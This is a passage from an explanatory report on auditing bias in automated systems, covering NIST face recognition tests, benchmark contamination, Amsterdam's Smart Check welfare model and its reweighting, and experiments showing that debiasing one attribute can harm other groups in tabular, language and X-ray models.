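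These comparisons over time are loose, because the 2019 ranges cover many algorithms and several sets of photographs, while the 2025 extremes come from individual algorithms searching one gallery. They show that very large gaps still exist, but not how much a typical gap has changed.

### What repeated testing cannot explain

NIST's results do not show why the gaps exist. Grother and colleagues did not try to relate errors to skin tone or other facial traits, and they did not train any algorithms. The results for Chinese developers suggest that training data matters, since those companies probably had more East Asian faces to train on. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarizes its verification results, also suggests that a group's under-representation in training data can raise its false positives. It attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of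 people with dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. These explanations are plausible, but testing one would require changing only the training data or only the camera.

The results also don't show that testing caused any vendor's improvement, because nearly every serious vendor enters, leaving no obvious untested group for comparison. NIST's scientists had been giving developers demographic results since 2017 in the hope that they would fix the differences, and in 2019 they wrote that this "may have happened in some cases". They thought a developer's main incentive in the test was to reduce false negatives overall, and an audit can measure a gap for years with little effect if vendors compete on a different metric. To change that incentive, NIST planned to report results in a way that would push developers toward equal false-positive rates.

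### Public benchmarks and faces the software has seen

Academic researchers usually test face recognition on public benchmarks. Both the benchmarks and the training collections often consist of celebrity photographs from the web, so the same person can easily end up in both. In *Contamination at the Operating Point* (November 2026), Dai, Taha and colleagues measured how much this overlap inflates the software's scores.

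They took a model trained on WebFace42M, a collection of about two million people, and tested it on MS1MV3, a collection of 93,431 people. They used separate software to look for people who appeared in both, and it flagged 88.6% of those in MS1MV3. They then removed the flagged people and any duplicates from the test, which left 10,102 people, and ran the unchanged model again. Each row of the table sets how often the model may wrongly match two strangers, and the other columns give the share of true matches it missed at that setting.

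| Permitted false matches | Missed, all people | Missed, after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The increase is largest at the strictest setting because unfamiliar people require a higher threshold. Training teaches the model to separate the people in its training data, so it scores very few of them as lookalikes. For those people, a tester can set a low threshold, which misses few true matches, and still have only one false match in a million. Unfamiliar people include more lookalikes, so the threshold has to rise, in this case from 0.34 to 0.53, and the model misses more true matches.

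Dai and colleagues also drew 20 random groups of the same size as the cleaned set. The error rate in these stayed close to the original, so the smaller number of people does not explain the difference. But the remaining people may have been harder to recognize, since someone missing from a collection of two million is probably more obscure and may have worse photographs. Testing a model trained on neither collection would help show how much of the difference this explains. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern is a good reason to distrust very low error rates on public benchmarks.

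Overlap can also distort a comparison between vendors. On the full set, a public rival missed 3.2 times as many matches as the model at the strictest setting. After the removal, the ratio fell to 1.5. Cleaning a collection in advance may not be enough, either. The creators of WebFace42M said they had removed people who appeared in IJB-C, a widely used benchmark, but Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the people in IJB-C were still in the training data.

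NIST's secrecy protects well against this problem, because a vendor cannot train on photographs it has never had, and most travelers and visa applicants are not celebrities. The protection is incomplete because other photographs of some of these people may be in a vendor's training data.

### What secrecy leaves open

Vendors do not have the test photographs, but NIST describes them and publishes similar examples. A vendor can collect its own visa-style portraits and train on those, which is a legitimate way to improve at a task that border agencies care about. The improvement may not extend to a blurred face on a shop's security camera, and the 2019 study used no surveillance or internet images.

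The choice of photographs can greatly change how many true matches a model misses. In a separate test of 150,000 people, Dai and colleagues used four random photographs of each person, and a model missed 18.5% of true matches at the strictest setting in the table above. When they used the first four photographs on file, which tended to look more alike, the same model missed 0.85%.

Critics have faulted NIST for using images that are too good. NIST replies that false-positive gaps appear even in high-quality portraits, so bad photographs aren't needed to reveal them. It concedes that bad photographs may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm. But poor images can also raise the total number of false positives, which this reply does not address. Grother gives an example in which a face only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score with a stranger's, and shows that false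 matches become more common as heads turn away from the camera. A threshold that works for portraits may therefore be too low for video.

Another limit is that vendors choose what to submit. The algorithms in the 2019 study were prototypes, not necessarily products on sale. A customer may also keep using an old version for years after its vendor has submitted a better one, so that NIST's latest result describes software the customer does not have. Grother illustrates this risk with the Lennon photographs.

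### Thresholds that police choose later

Police who buy exactly the software that NIST tested can still set it differently. NIST reports false positives at a stated threshold, but investigators have traditionally used none. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance. If the suspect is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, so the false-positive rate is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues consider differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives immaterial in this setting, because the result depends on how well a human reviewer rejects the wrong faces, which their study did not cover.

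Other products apply a threshold but let the investigator change it. Grother illustrates this with Clearview AI's software. The first search uses a threshold of 45 and returns nothing. The investigator can then lower the threshold to 42, and two faces with scores of 43.1 and 42.8 appear as leads. The algorithm's false-positive rate at 45 no longer applies to this search. Lowering the threshold also tends to add more wrong candidates from groups in which the software gives high scores to pairs of different people.

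A lead is supposed to be only the start of an investigation, but police do not always treat it that way. Grother cites Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after face recognition searches misidentified them.

In live surveillance, most of the people at risk from a false positive are bystanders. A camera at a stadium may compare tens of thousands of faces a day with a watchlist, and almost none of those people are on it. Operators often use the vendor's recommended threshold, which the vendor may have set using a different mix of people. NIST warns that if the crowd and the watchlist include more people from a group with a high false-positive rate, there will be more false alarms than the operator expects. It cites Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection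 regulator.

NIST advises operators to test the system they actually use and to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. That threshold raises the rate of missed matches for everyone, which a police force looking for a suspect may be unwilling to accept.

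## Amsterdam's welfare model: correcting one bias

Face recognition vendors repair their software in private, so an outsider can see whether an error gap has shrunk but not what the vendor changed. Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check, a model the city built to screen applications for welfare benefits. City staff audited the model, found that it wrongly flagged too many migrants, and altered its training data to correct this. The city then helped journalists test both the original and corrected versions, including on groups the correction did not target. The face-analysis audits had no measurements of errors by age from before the vendors' repairs.

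Normally, an Amsterdam caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and make unannounced home visits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which contained real errors. The city also hoped to protect applicants. As Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, people who receive too much have to pay it back, so catching a mistake early can keep them out of debt.

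### Fifteen features and 3,400 old cases

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each feature so that staff can see what produced a score.

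The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. Its target label, "investigation-worthy", recorded the judgment of city employees, which the city admitted was subjective. If employees had been harsher on one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group more often. The cases were also unrepresentative, because they covered only people already chosen for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries.

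### One set of results, four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published error rates for the original model by nationality. They imply the following results for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Result | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, nothing to investigate | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
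| Not flagged, nothing to investigate | 226 | 393 |

The second row contains the false positives, or wrong flags. An auditor can divide them by three different totals, and can also ignore errors and compare how many people the model flags.

| Metric | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
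| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The false positive share is the product of the two rows above it. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, and a third of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants.

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these metrics, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A city official could have cited that row as evidence that the model was, if anything, lenient toward non-Dutch applicants.

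The model also missed about 56% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation, compared with 41% of the non-Dutch ones. It isn't obvious which group this favors, because missed applicants avoid an investigation but, by the city's reasoning, may end up in debt.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. They thought the false discovery rate was mostly about efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, since the city only needs to know the outcomes for people it flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, investigators would also have to examine people the model had cleared.

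But two groups can have equal false positive shares while innocent people in one group are more likely to be flagged. In the figures above, 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the city's metric would show no bias, even though the model would have flagged 34% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the innocent Dutch ones.

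### How the city reweighted the data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

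The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern and wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, a form of debiasing that Kamiran and Calders describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Documentation from Holistic AI, which offers software for the method, gives the weight for each combination of group and label as

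weight = expected share ÷ observed share,

where the expected share is what the combination would have if group and label were unrelated. Suppose a city has 1,000 old cases, 400 of them non-Western, and half of all the cases are investigation-worthy. If nationality made no difference, half of each group would be investigation-worthy too.

| Group and label | Observed cases | Expected cases | Weight |
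|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worthy | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

(These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four combinations in the same directions.) The data scientists then retrain the model, and mistakes on cases with higher weights count for more. They do not change any labels or give the model anyone's nationality. After weighting, the two groups have the same proportion of investigation-worthy cases, so the model gains less from treating a feature as a hint about nationality.

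The method treats the original difference between the groups as something to remove. This makes sense if biased caseworkers caused it. If the difference was real, perhaps because newcomers find the forms harder to fill in, the reweighted data misrepresents how often each group makes mistakes.

In testing, the correction worked as the city intended, making the false positive shares almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In *Researchworthiness*, a public notice about the model in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

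### Parents and other groups outside the correction

The data scientists had corrected only for nationality. In the same tests, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The original model had also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap.

This is an off-target effect. The city did not notice it because its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children, a spokesperson later told the journalists. The mechanism is unknown, but reweighting changes how the model uses features that everyone has. For example, if the model came to rely less on the number of registered addresses and more on housing, its scores would change for every family in a certain type of home, whatever their nationality.

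Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postal codes. The journalists' data can't show whether this happened, because it covers gender, three age limits, two definitions of nationality, and full-time and part-time parenthood, but never in combination. The city's test also left out such intersectional subgroups, which *Gender Shades* had made famous.

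### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates a theorem when it calls such a trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" and writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved versions of it independently. Chouldechova's version follows from an equation that holds for any group:

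FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the proportion of investigation-worthy applications that the model misses. The base rate, p, is the proportion of the group's applications that are investigation-worthy. In the results above, p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones.

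Suppose the model had an FDR of 35% and an FNR of 50% for both groups. The equation then gives a false positive rate of about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 24% for Dutch ones. The rates must differ because p differs. In general, if two groups have different base rates and the model makes mistakes, it cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates all at once. (A model that flags nobody worth investigating is a trivial exception.)

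The theorem concerns exact equality on all three metrics, so narrowing one gap need not widen another. Amsterdam's figures provide an example. Suppose the city had changed only how the model treated non-Dutch applicants, so that it flagged 34.58% of them and was wrong about 39.60% of those flagged, the same rates as for Dutch applicants. The two groups would have the same share flagged, false discovery rate and false positive share. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 8. The gap in false negative rates would also shrink, from 15 points to 9, although non-Dutch applicants would now have the higher rate.

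This would be a bad repair. About 40.3% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so a model that picked them at random would be wrong 40.3% of the time, hardly worse than 39.6%. Measured by the false discovery rate, the repair would level down. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a model can equalize both the share flagged and the false discovery rate only if it catches a smaller proportion of the cases worth investigating in the group where they are more common. This difference is small when base rates are similar and grows as they diverge.

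Less drastic compromises are possible if a city will accept small gaps between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) worked out which combinations of error rates remain possible when groups may differ by a few percentage points. They found many models that came close to equality on all three of the theorem's metrics, even with moderately different base rates, and confirmed this on five real datasets. The city would still need features good enough to build a model that achieves one of these combinations.

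Amsterdam's trade-off probably arose from how the city repaired the model. Reweighting made the model less likely to flag non-Dutch applicants, so those it still flagged were likely to be the clearest cases, and a smaller share of those flags were wrong. Their false discovery rate was already lower than that of Dutch applicants, so the gap grew. The harm to parents has even less to do with the theorem, which compares different metrics for the same pair of groups and does not imply that helping migrants must hurt parents.

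### The live pilot of 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both differences reversed those in the original model.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The journalists found that it increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at picking the right people. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research site hosted by the city, reported in 2024 that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but more investigations with about the same success rate would mean more false positives. The site also described the bias analysis as inconclusive, while the journalists concluded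 that bias had returned in the opposite direction.

### Did reweighting cause the reversal?

The correction could itself have left Dutch applicants worse off. The data scientists chose the weights to cancel a pattern in old investigations, and if that pattern was weaker among new applicants, the same weights would overcorrect.

The city did not reweight by gender, and in testing the model was still harder on men after the correction. But in the pilot the gender gap reversed, as the nationality gap did. Something other than the reweighting probably changed the gender gap, and it may have changed the nationality gap too.

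One possible explanation for the reversal is that the model was trained on people whom caseworkers already suspected, but was then used on everyone who applied. But a lower base rate alone would not be enough to cause it. When the two groups had equal false positive shares in testing, the false positive rate was probably still higher for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of them had nothing to investigate. Most ordinary applicants in both groups have nothing to investigate, so if the false positive rates had stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged more often than Dutch ones. The opposite happened, so the kinds of people applying, or their scores, must have changed too.

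Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for this population and that raising it would have reduced the number of investigations. It considers the new bias harder to explain, but the threshold could have contributed if one group had many people who scored just above it. Recalculating the gaps at several higher thresholds would show whether it did.

The labels are another possible cause. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee decides that the application did not deserve investigation. If employees were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, more flags on those applicants would count as correct, and the model would seem to treat them better than it did. The pilot had more wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. The match may be a coincidence, but the city's judgments of who deserved investigation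 could have produced part of the difference in both cases.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be about twice its standard error and harder to attribute to chance. The journalists also compared several pairs of groups, which made at least one chance difference more likely.

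Finally, the comparison between the test and the pilot is not entirely reliable, especially for small differences. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were similar. The journalists could not check individual records because data protection law prevented the city from sharing them.

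Lighthouse Reports compared the reweighted model in the pilot with the original model on earlier applications, so both the model and the applicants had changed. A better test would run both versions on the same new applications and have investigators check everyone either version flagged, but a city would have to investigate more people to do this. Researchers can run a similar test in the laboratory by repairing one bias and measuring others on the same data. The evidence that reweighting harmed parents is stronger than the evidence that it caused the reversal, because the journalists compared how the two versions treated parents in testing, before the pilot introduced new applicants.

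### Stopping the model

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed with the decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year, but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated.

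The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022, before anyone had measured the model's bias in use. Its members argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some features in response, including age, but went ahead. The council objected to profiling applicants at all, so a better false positive share could not have answered its objection.

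Bias remained after the city stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to the caseworkers too. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

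In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism called on the government to halt its current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab helped lead the inquiry, and Amsterdam had consulted his laboratory about Smart Check. He told the University of Amsterdam that random checks are fairer and at least as effective. Random selection gives innocent people in every group the same chance of being investigated, but if few applications contain serious errors, most of the people it selects will have done nothing wrong.

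## Experiments that repair one measured bias and check the rest

Amsterdam's figures on parents come from one repair to one model, so the harm could have been due to chance. Three studies, using personal records, language models and chest X-rays, each tried several repairs on many models and then checked groups or settings that the repairs were not aimed at.

Researchers chose and applied the repairs in these studies, so none of the results describe a vendor's response to an audit. A vendor could collect new data, or drop a repair that damaged something else. The studies show how a repair can harm untested groups, but not how often companies' repairs do so.

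### Repairing for sex and measuring race

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 published debiasing methods on five datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a customer will default on a payment. Each dataset records two protected attributes, traits such as sex, race or age on which a system should not discriminate.

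The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They then repaired each model for one attribute and measured its fairness on the other. Their three metrics compared groups by their share of favorable predictions, their true positive rates, or an average of true and false positive rates. They tested each method in 120 scenarios (five datasets, two attributes, four models and three metrics) and averaged each scenario over 20 random splits of the data.

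| Method | What it does | Less fair on the other attribute | Large and statistically significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic records to balance the groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes borderline decisions to favor the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Makes fairness a goal of training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting | Gives some records more weight in training | 49.2% | 2.5% |
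| MAAT | Combines a model built for accuracy with one built for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some predictions to equalize error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

Chen and colleagues counted any fall in fairness, however small, so the average of 57.5% is less alarming than it looks. A repair with no real effect on the other attribute would show a fall about half the time by chance, and reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, showed one about that often. The last column, which covers only large falls, is more informative. Five of the 11 methods caused large falls in at least 40% of scenarios, and another five did so in fewer than 5%.

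Fair-SMOTE can worsen bias on one attribute while balancing another, because each record it adds has values for both. Suppose a bank has records of 300 approved men, a third of them non-white, and 100 approved women, a tenth of them non-white. It also has records of 300 rejected men and 300 rejected women, and a third of those rejected are non-white. To balance the sexes, the method invents 200 more approved women who resemble the existing ones, so about 180 of them are white. Men and women now have the same approval rate in the data. But the approval rate has risen from 42% to 54% for white applicants and only from 35% to 39% for non-white applicants. The racial gap has more than doubled, and a model trained on this data could learn it.

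Reject option classification adjusts predictions the model is unsure about. If men and white people tend to get more favorable predictions, then white women and non-white men will often be borderline, because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. Correcting the sex bias gives more white women a favorable result and more non-white men an unfavorable one, which widens the racial gap.

Chen and colleagues expected that repairing bias on one attribute would do less harm to fairness on another if the two were positively correlated, meaning that people disadvantaged on one tend to be disadvantaged on the other. In the extreme case, the two disadvantaged groups are the same people, so a repair for one is a repair for both. The results fit this expectation, with a correlation of −0.64 between how closely the attributes were related and how often fairness fell. But the evidence is thin,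 because it comes from five datasets in which the two attributes are almost unrelated (the correlations run from −0.07 to 0.10). Two healthcare datasets had nearly identical correlations, yet when the researchers repaired for sex, fairness by race fell in 74% of cases on one and 49% on the other.

Some of the harm may come from poor methods. When the researchers applied reject option classification to both attributes at once, it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-treated intersectional subgroups in only 6.7% of scenarios, compared with 90% for reweighting and 98.3% for MAAT. Repairing for both attributes reduced accuracy only slightly more than repairing for one, by an average of 2.4% instead of 2.1%. The loss in F1-score, which penalizes both missed cases and wrong flags, roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

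Overfitting is most harmful when reducing one bias worsens another, as when a repair helps women but hurts non-white applicants. The headline percentages overstate how often this happened because they also include repairs that failed to reduce the bias they targeted.

### Language models that got worse on the target too

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran a similar experiment on ten language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. They used StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotype is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotype is that he went to college and teaches, and the unrelated continuation is about dogs' tails.

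The researchers calculated three scores from the probabilities that a model gives these continuations:

- Language modeling score (LMS): the percentage of items on which the stereotype or the anti-stereotype is more probable than the unrelated sentence. The ideal is 100.
- Stereotype score (SS): the percentage on which the stereotype is more probable than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- Combined score (ICAT) = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

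A model with a language modeling score (LMS) of 90 and a stereotype score (SS) of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a repair lowers the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5, even though the model now stereotypes less. A model that always favored the stereotype or always favored the anti-stereotype would score zero.

Chand and colleagues tried four repairs. Two of them subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, one at a single layer and the other at five. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. In each model, they aimed each repair at one category at a time and measured all four categories afterward, for a total of 160 experiments.

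The combined score on the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. Scores on the other categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. On average, repairs aimed at profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points. Repairs aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

The profession score therefore fell by about the same amount whether the researchers targeted profession or race. That looks more like general damage to the model than bias moving from one group to another. Seven of the ten models had a lower average LMS after repair, and the smaller models generally lost more. A repair that lowers the score on its own target isn't overfitted in any of the three senses, because it doesn't improve even what was tested. But many other repairs reduced stereotyping in the targeted category while increasing it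 elsewhere.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to the way models store concepts. They found a gender direction by comparing a model's activations for pairs such as "He is" and "She is". If the directions for race and religion partly overlap, subtracting one also removes some of the other. An overlap is plausible because people often write about race and religion together, but the researchers inferred it from the scores and did not measure it.

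BiasEdit reduced the stereotype score on its target in 72.5% of experiments, compared with 35% to 45% for the other repairs. However, the researchers trained it on StereoSet examples, and if those included items they later scored, some of its success was overfitting to the test items. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that BiasEdit also significantly lowered the language modeling score of every model tested. In another experiment, described below, a BiasEdit repair for gender cut one small model's accuracy on easy science questions from 68% to 38%.

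StereoSet is a weak measure of bias. It has only 78 usable items on religion, so one item moves a score by 1.3 points, and critics have questioned whether some of its "stereotypes" are harmful or even coherent. It would also miss implicit bias that appears only when a model makes decisions.

### A repair that spread to other groups

Results on the same benchmark can also go the other way. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, asked models simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills. They identified the neurons that contributed most to the right answers and amplified them whenever the model ran. They then chose neurons using questions about one attribute only and measured the combined score on all three. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta:

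| Questions used to choose neurons | Gender score | Race score | Religion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.0 | 74.9 | 62.0 |
| Gender | 84.0 | 78.4 | 68.8 |
| Race | 85.5 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| Religion | 83.5 | 78.3 | 68.4 |

Every repair improved every score, and the race questions improved gender scores slightly more than the gender questions did. One explanation is that the model has a general representation of what counts as prejudice, which can be found using questions about any group.

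The benefit was less consistent across models. When the researchers used questions about all three attributes on Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, the gender score rose by almost 10 points, but the race score fell by about 2 and the religion score by about 3.

A repair can also improve the score while making the result worse. In one of the paper's examples, about an Eritrean man, the original model gave an 84% probability that he was taking food to a homeless shelter and an 11% probability that he was looking for a car to steal. After the repair, both probabilities were about 50%. Pan and colleagues present this as successful debiasing because StereoSet rewards an even balance, but most people would surely prefer the original.

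In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired gender and race bias in small, older models, and also report improvements on nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Some repairs overcorrected. TinyBERT's overall score on a different benchmark, where 50 is again neutral, fell from 58.2 to 46.2, so the model now leaned toward anti-stereotypes.

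### X-ray models in a different hospital

The first two studies changed which group the researchers measured. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, kept the groups the same and changed the hospital. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect one of three conditions or a healthy chest, and divided patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. They compared ordinary training with five other methods, most of them meant to reduce bias.

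The researchers counted the errors most likely to delay treatment, such as calling a sick patient healthy. With ordinary training, models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some of the debiasing methods closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. The researchers measured this on Boston patients whom the models had not seen in training, so the models had not just memorized the training images.

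Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were reliably more accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. It was stronger in the other eight, with a correlation of 0.98 for one condition when patients were grouped by age.

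A model can lose its fairness because a move affects groups differently. One model, trained in California without any debiasing, wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The gap elsewhere equals the gap at home plus the difference between these changes:

0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.2 points.

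The repairs in this study mostly brought real improvements, but only for a single hospital's patients. The five negative results are closer to a trade-off, since choosing the fairest model for Boston would tend to mean choosing a less fair one elsewhere.

### Does it help to remove demographic information?

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to pick models that would stay fair. A model trained only to detect disease still learns features that reveal a patient's age, sex or race. The models whose features revealed least about these traits had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. The best training method was DANN, which trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's features, while training the model to produce features that make this prediction harder.

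This average covers 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient grouping. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which 42 results could not produce. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same results, so they overstate the strength of the evidence. For the healthy-chest task, however, models with smaller error gaps had larger gaps in calibration, so the reliability of a predicted risk of, say, 30% differed more between groups.

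Later work has questioned whether removing demographic information is a sensible goal at all. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing it can create new bias when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If a model's features reveal nothing about group membership, it must flag the same share of each group. If it flags 20% of each, it misses at least a third of the sick people in the first group and wrongly flags healthy people in the second. Whatever share it flags, the two groups' overall error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between their disease rates.

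In an experiment on one dataset of personal records, removing group information widened the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. A more limited version reduced the gap to 3 points. It removes group differences only among people with the same outcome so that, for example, sick patients in both groups look alike to the model, and so do healthy ones. If the model is moved to a place where the disease is more common in one group, error rates remain equal as long as sick and healthy patients still look the same as before, which a different scanner could change. The method can also narrow the gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

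These findings conflict less with Yang and colleagues' than they seem to. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods do not fully remove demographic information, and they suspect that earlier benefits came from this incomplete removal. Partial removal might discourage a model from using age or race as a shortcut while preserving the medical information that goes with them. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) provides some support. When Askari and Golnari removed only the demographic information that a simple linear model could detect, the rates at which X-ray models called sick patients healthy differed less by age. They tested this repair on patients from the same dataset, so it may not work at another hospital.

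### Repairs that did carry over

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, took an X-ray model trained on Stanford's images and replaced only its final layer with a classifier built from many small decision trees. They also added training images in rounds, choosing those for which its predictions were least certain. Gaps by sex, age and race shrank on both the Stanford images and those from Boston.

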